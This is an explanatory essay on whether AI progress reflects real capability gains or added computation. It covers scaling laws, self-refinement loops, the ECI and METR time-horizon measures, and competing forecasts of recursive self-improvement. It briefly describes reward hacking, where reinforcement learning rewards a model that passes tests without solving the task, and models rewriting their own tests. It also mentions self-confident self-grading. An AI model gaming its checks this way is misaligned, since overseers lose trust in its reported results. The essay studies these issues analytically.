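# Can AI progress stall in unproductive loops? Telling real capability gains from added computation

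## What computation, capability and an unproductive loop are

AI progress is growth in what AI systems can do, such as hold a conversation, write a working program or prove a theorem. Most of the systems at issue are language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then train them further to carry out tasks. Building and running a language model takes a great deal of calculation, and the companies have spent more and more on it while the models got better. So any improvement has at least two possible explanations. Researchers may have found a better way to build the model, or somebody may have paid for more calculation. Calculation can also be wasted. A model can repeat the same steps for an hour, train on its own mistakes, or get better at a test without getting better at what the test was supposed to measure.

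The worry about waste has grown as AI development has come to rely more on models' own output. Models revise their own drafts, learn from answers they wrote, and write code that developers use to build the next model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on such methods from 2024 to 2026, 74% of which appeared in 2026.

### Compute and what it buys

Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses, counted in arithmetic operations. A language model is a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights so that the guess would have been a little better. Training compute is all the calculation used to make the model this way. Once the model is finished, its weights normally stay fixed, and the calculation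 used to produce each answer is called inference compute. A company can use more inference compute per question by letting the model write out a long train of reasoning or make several attempts before it answers. Up to a point, more of one kind of compute can make up for less of the other. Chen and colleagues cite work by Snell and others in which extra search and revision at inference could improve results more than using the same compute on a larger model.

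Scaling laws describe how a model's error in predicting text falls as training compute grows, with the model and its training text growing to match. The curve is smooth enough that researchers use small models to forecast large ones, but each further improvement takes much more compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by a tenth. A model trained with 1 unit of compute has an error of 3.00. With 10 units the error is 2.70, with 100 it is 2.43, and with 1,000 it is about 2.19. Charts of this kind usually plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width, so the improvement looks steady. It is steady per tenfold increase, but each extra unit of compute helps far less than the ones before. The first step took 9 extra units and reduced the error by 0.30, while the last took 900 and reduced it by about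 0.24.

The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls as researchers find better algorithms and better data. Forecasters measure this drop as software progress, and multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency to get effective compute. Scaling laws also describe prediction error rather than the tasks people use models for, so we can't tell from a smooth fall in error which tasks a model will be able to do.

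Much recent training uses reinforcement learning (RL) to improve performance on tasks directly. The model tries a problem many times, and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed and adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. RL works best where a computer can tell success from failure, as with a math problem whose answer is known or a program that has to pass a set of tests. Such a test is an external check, meaning a source of correction outside the model. The check can still be a poor one, because if the model can pass the tests without solving the problem, RL will reward that too.

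### Loops at three scales

An unproductive loop is a repeated process that keeps using compute after it has stopped adding capability or moving a task forward. Neither repetition nor falling returns alone make a loop unproductive. Chen and colleagues report a comparison of 34 ways of using extra inference compute. The best one gained 7.1 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with roughly twenty times the compute. That is a lot of compute for the gain, but the loop was still productive because it improved the results.

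The smallest loop runs inside a single task. A model writes a draft, criticises it and writes another, or it takes an action on a computer, looks at the result and acts again. Each round builds on the model's own text and any information from outside. The answer should improve or the task should get closer to completion, but the weights don't change, so the model keeps none of the improvement when the task ends. When the loop stalls, the model rewords what it already had. The survey describes an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new content fell by 55% over the rounds, but a single checking step at the third round was enough to restart progress. A loop can also make answers worse. The survey cites an earlier finding by Huang and others that a model without outside feedback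 mostly fails to correct its own reasoning and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

In the next loop, which runs through training, a model produces solutions, a filter picks the good ones, the model trains on those, and the improved model produces the next batch. Training is supposed to improve the weights and, with them, the model's success on problems it has not seen. A stall can be a plateau, but worse outcomes are possible. Performance can decline. The survey describes runs of RL on programming tasks in which the chance of a correct first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes nearly to zero, even though the reward came from a genuine test. Scores can also rise while accuracy stays the same. This happens when a model grades its own answers, because it tends to reward the mistakes it is most confident about.

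The largest loop runs from one generation of models to the next. AI systems write code, run experiments and find better algorithms, and their makers use the results to build a stronger system, which then helps build the one after it. Each successor should be better, and perhaps arrive sooner. According to the survey, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, while people still chose which research problems to pursue. Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs, has sped up calculations and scheduling in the company's own data centres. A stall would be harder to see from outside than in the smaller loops, because the AI systems would still produce more code and more experiments, even if the next model came no sooner and was no better than it would have been without them. The survey mentions a mild case called "scientific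 amnesia", in which a company trains a model over many rounds and the model keeps what it learned, but no knowledge builds up about how to run the next round.

Cutting across these three scales is the distinction on which Chen and colleagues build their survey. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed judge outside it. Open-ended recursive self-improvement changes the system and also the standard or the machinery by which it improves. A model that rewrites a program until it passes a given set of tests is doing the bounded kind. If it may rewrite the tests as well, it has started on the other. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study bounded self-refinement, which matters for anyone who wants to argue from them to runaway progress or to its impossibility. (The survey's authors point out that they can see what the leading companies do only through what those companies publish.)

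A bounded loop should eventually stop improving. When it does, it may have made all the gains its judge can support, and further progress then requires a better judge rather than more rounds. The survey ranks proof checkers as the strongest judges because they never accept a false proof. Program tests, which can miss errors, come next, followed by other models acting as judges and then the model's own confidence. Researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with stronger judges, though the survey calls this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. It also describes a failure that none of these judges would catch, in which a loop runs stably and without gaming its judge toward a goal that is no longer worth reaching.

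An open-ended loop doesn't even have a fixed judge. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can correctly tell, for every change a system might make to itself, whether the change is an improvement. In practice, people make the change and then measure the result.

### Two ways of measuring capability

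Capability is what a system can do across tasks. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark score is evidence of capability, as an exam mark is evidence of knowing a subject, but it can mislead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the office of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

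That index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Once all the good models score near 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer tell them apart, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them, which lets it place old and new models on the same scale. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It has no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher on software engineering alone, a difference the single score hides.

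The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, and it is expressed in human working time. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly software work, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the time a person needed, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% (or 80%, for a stricter standard). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes, which means that GPT-4 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a software engineer 4 minutes. This success rate is an average, and a model can do much better on some tasks than on others of similar length. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, and according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of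 between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and sometimes succeeds at the rest.

An AI's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, expressed as the time they take people. It is often mistaken for how long the AI can work unattended, but models usually finish the tasks much faster than people did. Horizons also depend on the kind of work, and METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a computer screen. Estimates for single models are imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. For its successor, Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The task set had too few long tasks to give more precise estimates. *AI R&D-relevant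 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The overall trend is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that single horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, while the time they took to double changed by less than 10%.

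Put the two measures on ordinary charts and they seem to disagree. The ECI climbs in something like a straight line and the time horizon shoots upward. Both can describe the same models. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Take that exchange rate and imagine a field that gains 10 points every year:

| Year | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
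| 0 | 140 | 30 minutes |
| 1 | 150 | 2 hours |
| 2 | 160 | 8 hours |
| 3 | 170 | 32 hours |

The ECI score in the middle column rises by the same amount each year, so it plots as a straight line. The time horizon in the right-hand column is multiplied by the same factor each year, so it plots as an exponential curve, or as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Progress in this imaginary field has not sped up, even though the time horizon grows by more each year. A change of slope on the ECI chart, or a bend in the time horizon on a logarithmic axis, would be a sign that the pace had changed.

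The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model would need only a modest gain in ability to make the first increase.

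### Whether, why and how fast

Arguments about stalling often mix up three questions: whether a system improved, what caused the improvement, and whether the rate of improvement changed. Suppose a company uses ten times more compute every year and its models gain 10 ECI points every year. The models have improved, and compute may be the whole cause, but progress is not accelerating, because the rate of improvement is constant. If the company then stops increasing its compute and its models still gain 10 points every year, the rate is unchanged, but something else must be causing the improvement.

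Evidence tends to bear on one of these questions more than on the others. Epoch AI studied the rate of progress and found that it had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautioned that other work may not have sped up in the same way. METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 addressed cause as well as rate. Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI doing AI research. The claim about cause needs its own evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most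 informative, so outsiders have to take much of the case on trust.

People answer this question in three ways. Some think recent progress has come largely from companies using more computation, and that loops in which AI builds on its own output gradually stall unless something outside keeps correcting them. Others think the gains are real and have begun to compound, because better AI now speeds up the development of better AI. A third group thinks we can't yet tell which of these views is right with the measures we have.

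## The view that progress is mostly bought with computation and its loops run down

People who hold this view accept that models have improved, but they doubt that models would keep improving if companies stopped multiplying the compute behind them. They also doubt that AI systems could make up for the missing compute by doing AI research themselves.

### The price of each step

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued the point about compute in a series of essays since early 2025. One of his examples is a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Accuracy on a difficult school mathematics contest rises in a nearly straight line as compute grows. But the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor, and brute force scales the same way. Someone opening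 a combination lock by trying every number needs up to 1,000 tries for three digits, 10,000 for four and 100,000 for five, so ten times the effort gets one more digit. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord writes that a chart of this kind can't show whether o1 does any better than that. He guesses that it does, since otherwise it would hardly have taken so long to develop, but OpenAI's data don't show by how much.

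Training also takes far more compute for each improvement. GPT-3 took roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times as much as GPT-3. In the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, halving the prediction error took about a million times as much compute. Engineers in most fields would think a method was failing if each visible improvement took 70 times the resources.

*Scaling AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives old estimates of how often a model's programs would pass their tests at different computing budgets. The last column of the table shows the average cost of each extra percentage point in the pass rate.

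| Computing budget | Programs that pass | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | about 65% | |
| $100 million | about 75% | $9 million |
| $1 billion | about 80% | $180 million |
| $1 trillion | about 90% | $100 billion |

These numbers are out of date. Even when CSET wrote, users had beaten them by finding better ways to apply existing models, which CSET took as a sign that ingenuity can outdo spending. The table also makes the returns look worse than they are, because a pass rate can't go above 100%. The failure rate falls from 35% to 25%, 20% and finally 10%, and each tenfold increase in budget removes between a fifth and three tenths of the remaining failures. The method keeps working at about the same rate, but each further reduction of that size requires ten times the budget.

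Ord thinks reinforcement learning (RL) has made this harder to escape. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) argues that RL helps mostly by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, with only a modest improvement at a fixed answer length. Another of his essays, *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, measures this on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. RL added 6 percentage points at the same reasoning length, and letting the model reason up to 30 times as long added another 28, so 82% of the gain came from inference compute. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every question. But Ord notes that the training also taught the model to use the longer reasoning, so RL deserves some of the credit for the 28 points too.

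### What gets lost between AI help and faster progress

If people can't keep multiplying compute, AI systems might find better methods faster than people would. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks they will help a great deal but won't lead to a takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he says recursive self-improvement would require models to keep producing better models, each round to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process to continue without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

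One source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, can run experiments all night to lower a model's prediction error. But people don't always find a model with lower error more useful, and the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together without improving one measure at the expense of others. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially in doing so without making the model worse elsewhere. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that automatically searched for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

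Another source is that agents get in each other's way. Copies of one model tend to propose similar ideas, and they wait for the same few people to direct them and for the same experiments to finish. Lambert writes that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but that few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks every day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about jobs that can be only partly divided. If agents can share out 80% of a project and a person has to do the other 20%, the project goes 2.5 times as fast with 4 agents, 4.5 times as fast with 40, and just under 5 times as fast with 400, and adding more agents can never get it past 5 times.

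People also have to decide who gets the computers. Experiments on a leading model can use a large part of a company's budget, and Lambert doubts that any company would let AI systems use billions of dollars of compute without supervision. He considers this a minor drag. He thinks all these frictions stem from what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake. The more science learns about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more.

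Lambert draws on his experience of training models and doesn't measure any of these losses. The limit of 5 in the example depends on the 20% of the work that stays with a person. If AI took over all but 5% of the work, the limit would be 20. Lambert replies that AI systems managing other AI systems will soon run into the same trouble. His forecast that progress will look "more linear than exponential" is also hard to check without a unit, since steady progress looks linear when measured by the ECI but not by time horizon.

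Some experimental evidence supports the claim about narrow research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose findings the agents couldn't look up. Each agent had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, with $3,000 to spend on using the model, further credits for running experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

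The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the human reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started well, with ideas close to those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their revision loop also ran down despite useful criticism. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers found later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

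Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. R&D World reports that members of the core team have publicly said recursive self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and that the team couldn't fully test Claude Fable 5, which is deliberately limited on advanced AI research. Epoch AI has since built a benchmark, InnovationEval, to test whether AI can automate AI research. Stewart (2026) summarizes the answer in *The Epoch Brief* as "not yet".

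METR's assessment of Anthropic points the other way. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI help, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. Even taken at face value, METR's estimate is compatible with the rejected papers, because an agent that can't complete a research project can still save a lot of time for a person who chooses the questions and notices when an approach has failed. Lambert also expects this kind of help, but he denies that each round of it will bring a larger gain than the one before.

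### What happens if spending slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) base a specific forecast on this view in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute that companies used for research and training also grew at a constant rate. In their model, the growth in compute explains the growth in time horizon.

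They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and C is training compute. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, and that experiments need compute, which they call E:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The number β is above zero, so each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more experimental compute than the last, because good ideas get harder to find. The number λ describes how much faster research goes when there is more compute for experiments. If E keeps growing at a steady rate, A ends up growing at λ/β times that rate. More compute therefore helps twice, once by making training runs larger and again by paying for the experiments that improve the algorithms. Assuming that training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, this gives:

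growth rate of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, so ε must have been constant too.

The paper uses rough values of 0.45 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, if compute grows fourfold every year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, as it did in the data. If compute only doubles every year, which is half the growth rate on the logarithmic scale the equation uses, the time horizon takes almost 14 months to double, so progress continues at half the speed. If compute stopped growing altogether, the algorithms would keep improving for a while, but more and more slowly.

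Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant using two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in training compute. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and one slope fitted both families well. But they estimated most of these time horizons from other benchmarks, the line flattened somewhat at its upper end, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

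They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. On these projections, a time horizon of one month at 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower compute growth. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays are longer still, and even a one-week time horizon at 50% success is delayed by seven years instead of two.

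All of this assumes that compute is the only limit on research. The paper acknowledges that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without any more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. But better algorithms don't increase the number of human researchers, whereas they do increase the amount of work AI researchers can do on the same chips. If AI labour replaces E in the equation for A, better algorithms therefore affect how fast algorithms improve. Growth then runs away if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. The paper's value of 0.95 for λ/β would mean that growth slows down, but the ratio is too uncertain to base a forecast on.

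Each round of a runaway would also take time. In a 2026 paper on the mathematics of self-improvement, Ord shows that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the rounds shrink toward zero length. If a new generation always takes three months, there are only four generations in a year, and each can add only a finite amount. This gives sceptics little reassurance, because growth with rounds of fixed length could still be faster than exponential.

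The model is already in some tension with the record. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020. If total compute has grown as steadily, the time horizon should have grown at a steady pace too, but Epoch AI also found that progress in programming and mathematics sped up. Companies may have increased their experimental compute faster than their training compute, which would reconcile the model with this finding, but they publish too little about their experiments for outsiders to check.

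### Usefulness and falling prices

Critics of Ord's argument point out that a benchmark score is not the same as usefulness. Suppose a piece of software needs ten programs to work, and each fails independently. At CSET's pass rate of 65%, the software works about 1% of the time. At 80% this rises to 11%, and at 90% to 35%. The budget still rises enormously, but the later percentage points are worth much more than the early ones. The forum post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* makes a similar point about inference. If a query costing $100,000 can solve an open research problem and one costing $100 can't, the extra money may be well spent, however flat the curve. Its author isn't sure whether this is actually the case. Ord accepts that the financial returns could grow fast enough to justify the cost, at least until power, chips or data run short.

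Another reply is that models use more compute partly because people give them bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the cost of the AI with the cost of a person doing the same task. If a model costs $5 to run on a job for which a person would charge $200, and its successor costs $50 on a job for which a person would charge $2,000, the successor uses ten times as much compute but still costs 2.5% of the human price. On this definition, a gain counts as inference scaling only if it comes from paying a larger fraction of the human price. This answers the worry that AI labour will become too expensive to compete with human labour, but not the worry about supply, since the bigger job still needs ten times as many chips.

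Meanwhile, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, about a 725th of the price. The fall is fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* uses falling costs of this kind to answer Ord directly. It agrees that RL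 makes harder tasks possible at a high inference cost, but argues that the cost soon falls.

Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency, since a company can cut its profit or sell at a loss. But some of the fall in prices does come from better engineering, and some of that engineering comes from AI. In a small example of AI improving AI, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July 2026 and partly credited another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding ways to run the calculations faster (Willison, 2026).

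The size of the fall depends on which prices are counted. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from about 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for model quality, and found that prices roughly halved in a year, far less than a 13-fold fall. Roodman followed the cheapest model that could reach a given score, while Zhu followed prices across the whole market. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more and more text per task, which cancelled out the lower rates. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the index a lot but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

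Falling prices show that progress doesn't come only from more computation, since a model can now get the same score for a 725th of the price. Ord answers that better algorithms make every step cheaper without changing the ratio between steps, so a step that cost ten times as much as the one before still does. That is true, but it matters less when the price falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a step that costs ten times as much becomes affordable on the same budget in about 11 months, and progress could continue at a steady pace without any increase in spending. Whether it would continue depends on what makes the price fall. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need ever more compute. If they are right, freezing the compute budget would also slow the fall in prices.

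### What this view predicts

The real test would be a few years of slower compute growth. If this view is right, capability growth should then slow roughly in proportion, even if AI systems are writing all the code by then. Someone who believes the gains compound would expect AI researchers to make up much of the difference. Those who think present measures can't settle the question would expect the results to leave room for argument. The test hasn't come yet. Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing through 2030, and its *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year.

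Under Lambert's argument, AI help can raise the pace of progress while compute keeps growing, but only up to a point. As agents take over engineering and routine experiments, the pace should rise with each change, then level off until something else removes the next obstacle. If the pace kept rising from one generation of models to the next while compute grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence against the view.

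The view also affects how a company should divide its chips between research agents and experiments, since a chip running an agent can't run the experiments the agent proposes. If experiments limit progress, a company that moves a large share of its chips from experiments to agents should fall behind a rival that doesn't. If research labour is the limit, that company should pull ahead.

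## The view that gains are real and have begun to compound

People who hold this view agree with Ord and Lambert that compute matters, but disagree with them about what happens as AI systems take over more of the research. They think AI already greatly speeds up AI development, and that this speedup will grow as the models improve.

### When a feedback loop speeds up

In this loop, each generation of models helps build the next. AI systems speed up the research that produces better algorithms and training data. A company can use these to train a more capable model on the same chips or to run more copies of the model it has, and either way AI does more research in the next round. Companies also keep buying chips, but the loop could in principle run without new ones.

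A feedback loop like this doesn't have to accelerate. Forethought gives the example of an economy, which uses some of what it produces to build more machines and factories. An economy can still grow at a steady percentage for decades. Growth accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Whether the doublings get shorter depends on the returns to software research, often written r. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter defines r so that doubling the total research effort to date multiplies the software's efficiency by 2^r. So efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

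To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling software efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research per month. Each doubling of total research effort takes twice as much work as the last, because it requires as much new research as has been done so far. If r is 1, the chips do twice as much research per month after each doubling, so the next doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, they do four times as much, and the next doubling takes half as long. If r is 0.5, they do only 41% more, and the next doubling takes 41% longer.

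The table compares two imaginary companies whose first doubling of software efficiency takes ten months. At the first company, each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, which means r is about 1.5 under the assumptions above. At the second, each later doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, so r is about 0.8.

| Doubling | Months it takes (0.8) | Total months (0.8) | Months it takes (1.2) | Total months (1.2) |
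|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 8 | 18 | 12 | 22 |
| 5th | 4.1 | 33.6 | 20.7 | 74.4 |
| 10th | 1.3 | 44.6 | 51.6 | 260 |
| 20th | 0.14 | 49.4 | 320 | 1,867 |

Twenty doublings make the software about a million times as efficient. The first company completes them in just over four years, and the last one takes about four days. Its total time never passes 50 months, however many doublings it makes. No real company could keep speeding up like this forever, because training a model takes time and there is a limit to how efficient algorithms can become. The second company needs more than 155 years for the same twenty doublings, so its loop has fizzled even though its AI researchers never stop finding improvements.

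Nobody knows whether the true value of r is above or below 1. The ratio λ/β in Whitfill and colleagues' model measures the same thing, and their rough value of 0.95 is just below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides, according to Epoch AI's essay, which describes two problems that bias them in opposite directions. One is that many estimates assume software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. The essay's own estimate is closer to ten, with a range from 2 to 50, and a faster rate would raise the estimates of r.

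The other problem is that some software progress may come from larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small experiments, and 26 times as efficient in experiments with thirty times as much compute. The design was the same in both cases, so no further research produced the difference. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, the estimates count gains from scale as gains from research, and a company with a fixed number of chips couldn't repeat those gains. The essay argues that this makes a runaway loop less likely, but still gives roughly a 15% chance to software improving a hundred-thousandfold in one year.

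### Working backwards from doubled progress

The threshold describes what would happen once AI did all the research. People still do much of it, so the more immediate question is how much AI helps them. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) then worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce that speedup. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

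The calculation uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra progress. For example, if progress used to be 2 units a year, with 1 from compute and 1 from software, doubling it to 4 units requires 3 from software, which must therefore improve three times as fast as before. If software used to supply two thirds of the progress instead of half, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

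Next, Cotra divides software progress between researchers' labour and the compute they use for experiments. She assumes that both matter about equally and combines them in a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

rate of software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

Doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 41%. If experiment compute has grown no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Software progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast therefore needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.

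The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that works faster uses up its easy improvements sooner, and each later one takes more work. More staff and more compute used to make up for this. The number of staff still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to provide increasing help to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may have reached about 10 times after several months of faster progress, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

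An uplift of 10 here means every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. That is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would have to coordinate and would often wait for each other. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

The result depends heavily on the exponents. If labour's exponent is 0.7 and compute's is 0.3, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 2.7 to 4.8. If the exponents are swapped, it becomes 10 to 39. If Anthropic's experiment compute has grown faster than it used to, a smaller uplift from AI would explain the same progress. So if METR is right and experiment compute has stayed on its old trend, Anthropic's researchers are probably working more than twice as fast. But we can't use the calculation to tell an uplift of 5 from one of 30, so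 the agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is weaker evidence than it looks.

Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, progress must be twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If the speedup from AI keeps growing as models improve, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

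The gains compound only if the pace keeps rising because the models keep improving. A doubled pace doesn't show this, since Lambert also expects a speed-up, but one that later levels off. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent the pace from continuing to rise, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### What a fourfold uplift is worth

A dispute from the spring of 2026 shows how much the conclusion depends on the formula. In April, Anthropic published a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's technical staff had estimated in a survey that the model made them about 4 times as productive as they would be without AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as putting the effect on its overall progress at less than a doubling. The company thought a doubling would require staff to be about 40 times as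 productive, roughly ten times the survey estimate.

Ryan Greenblatt got a very different answer from the same 4, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. His formula gives labour slightly more weight than compute:

rate of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With 4 times the labour and the same compute, software improves about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt assumes that software supplies two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the other third, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). Doubling overall progress would take only about 5.3 times the labour. With 40 times the labour, the formula would give more than a fivefold speed-up in overall progress, although Greenblatt doesn't trust it for changes much above thirtyfold.

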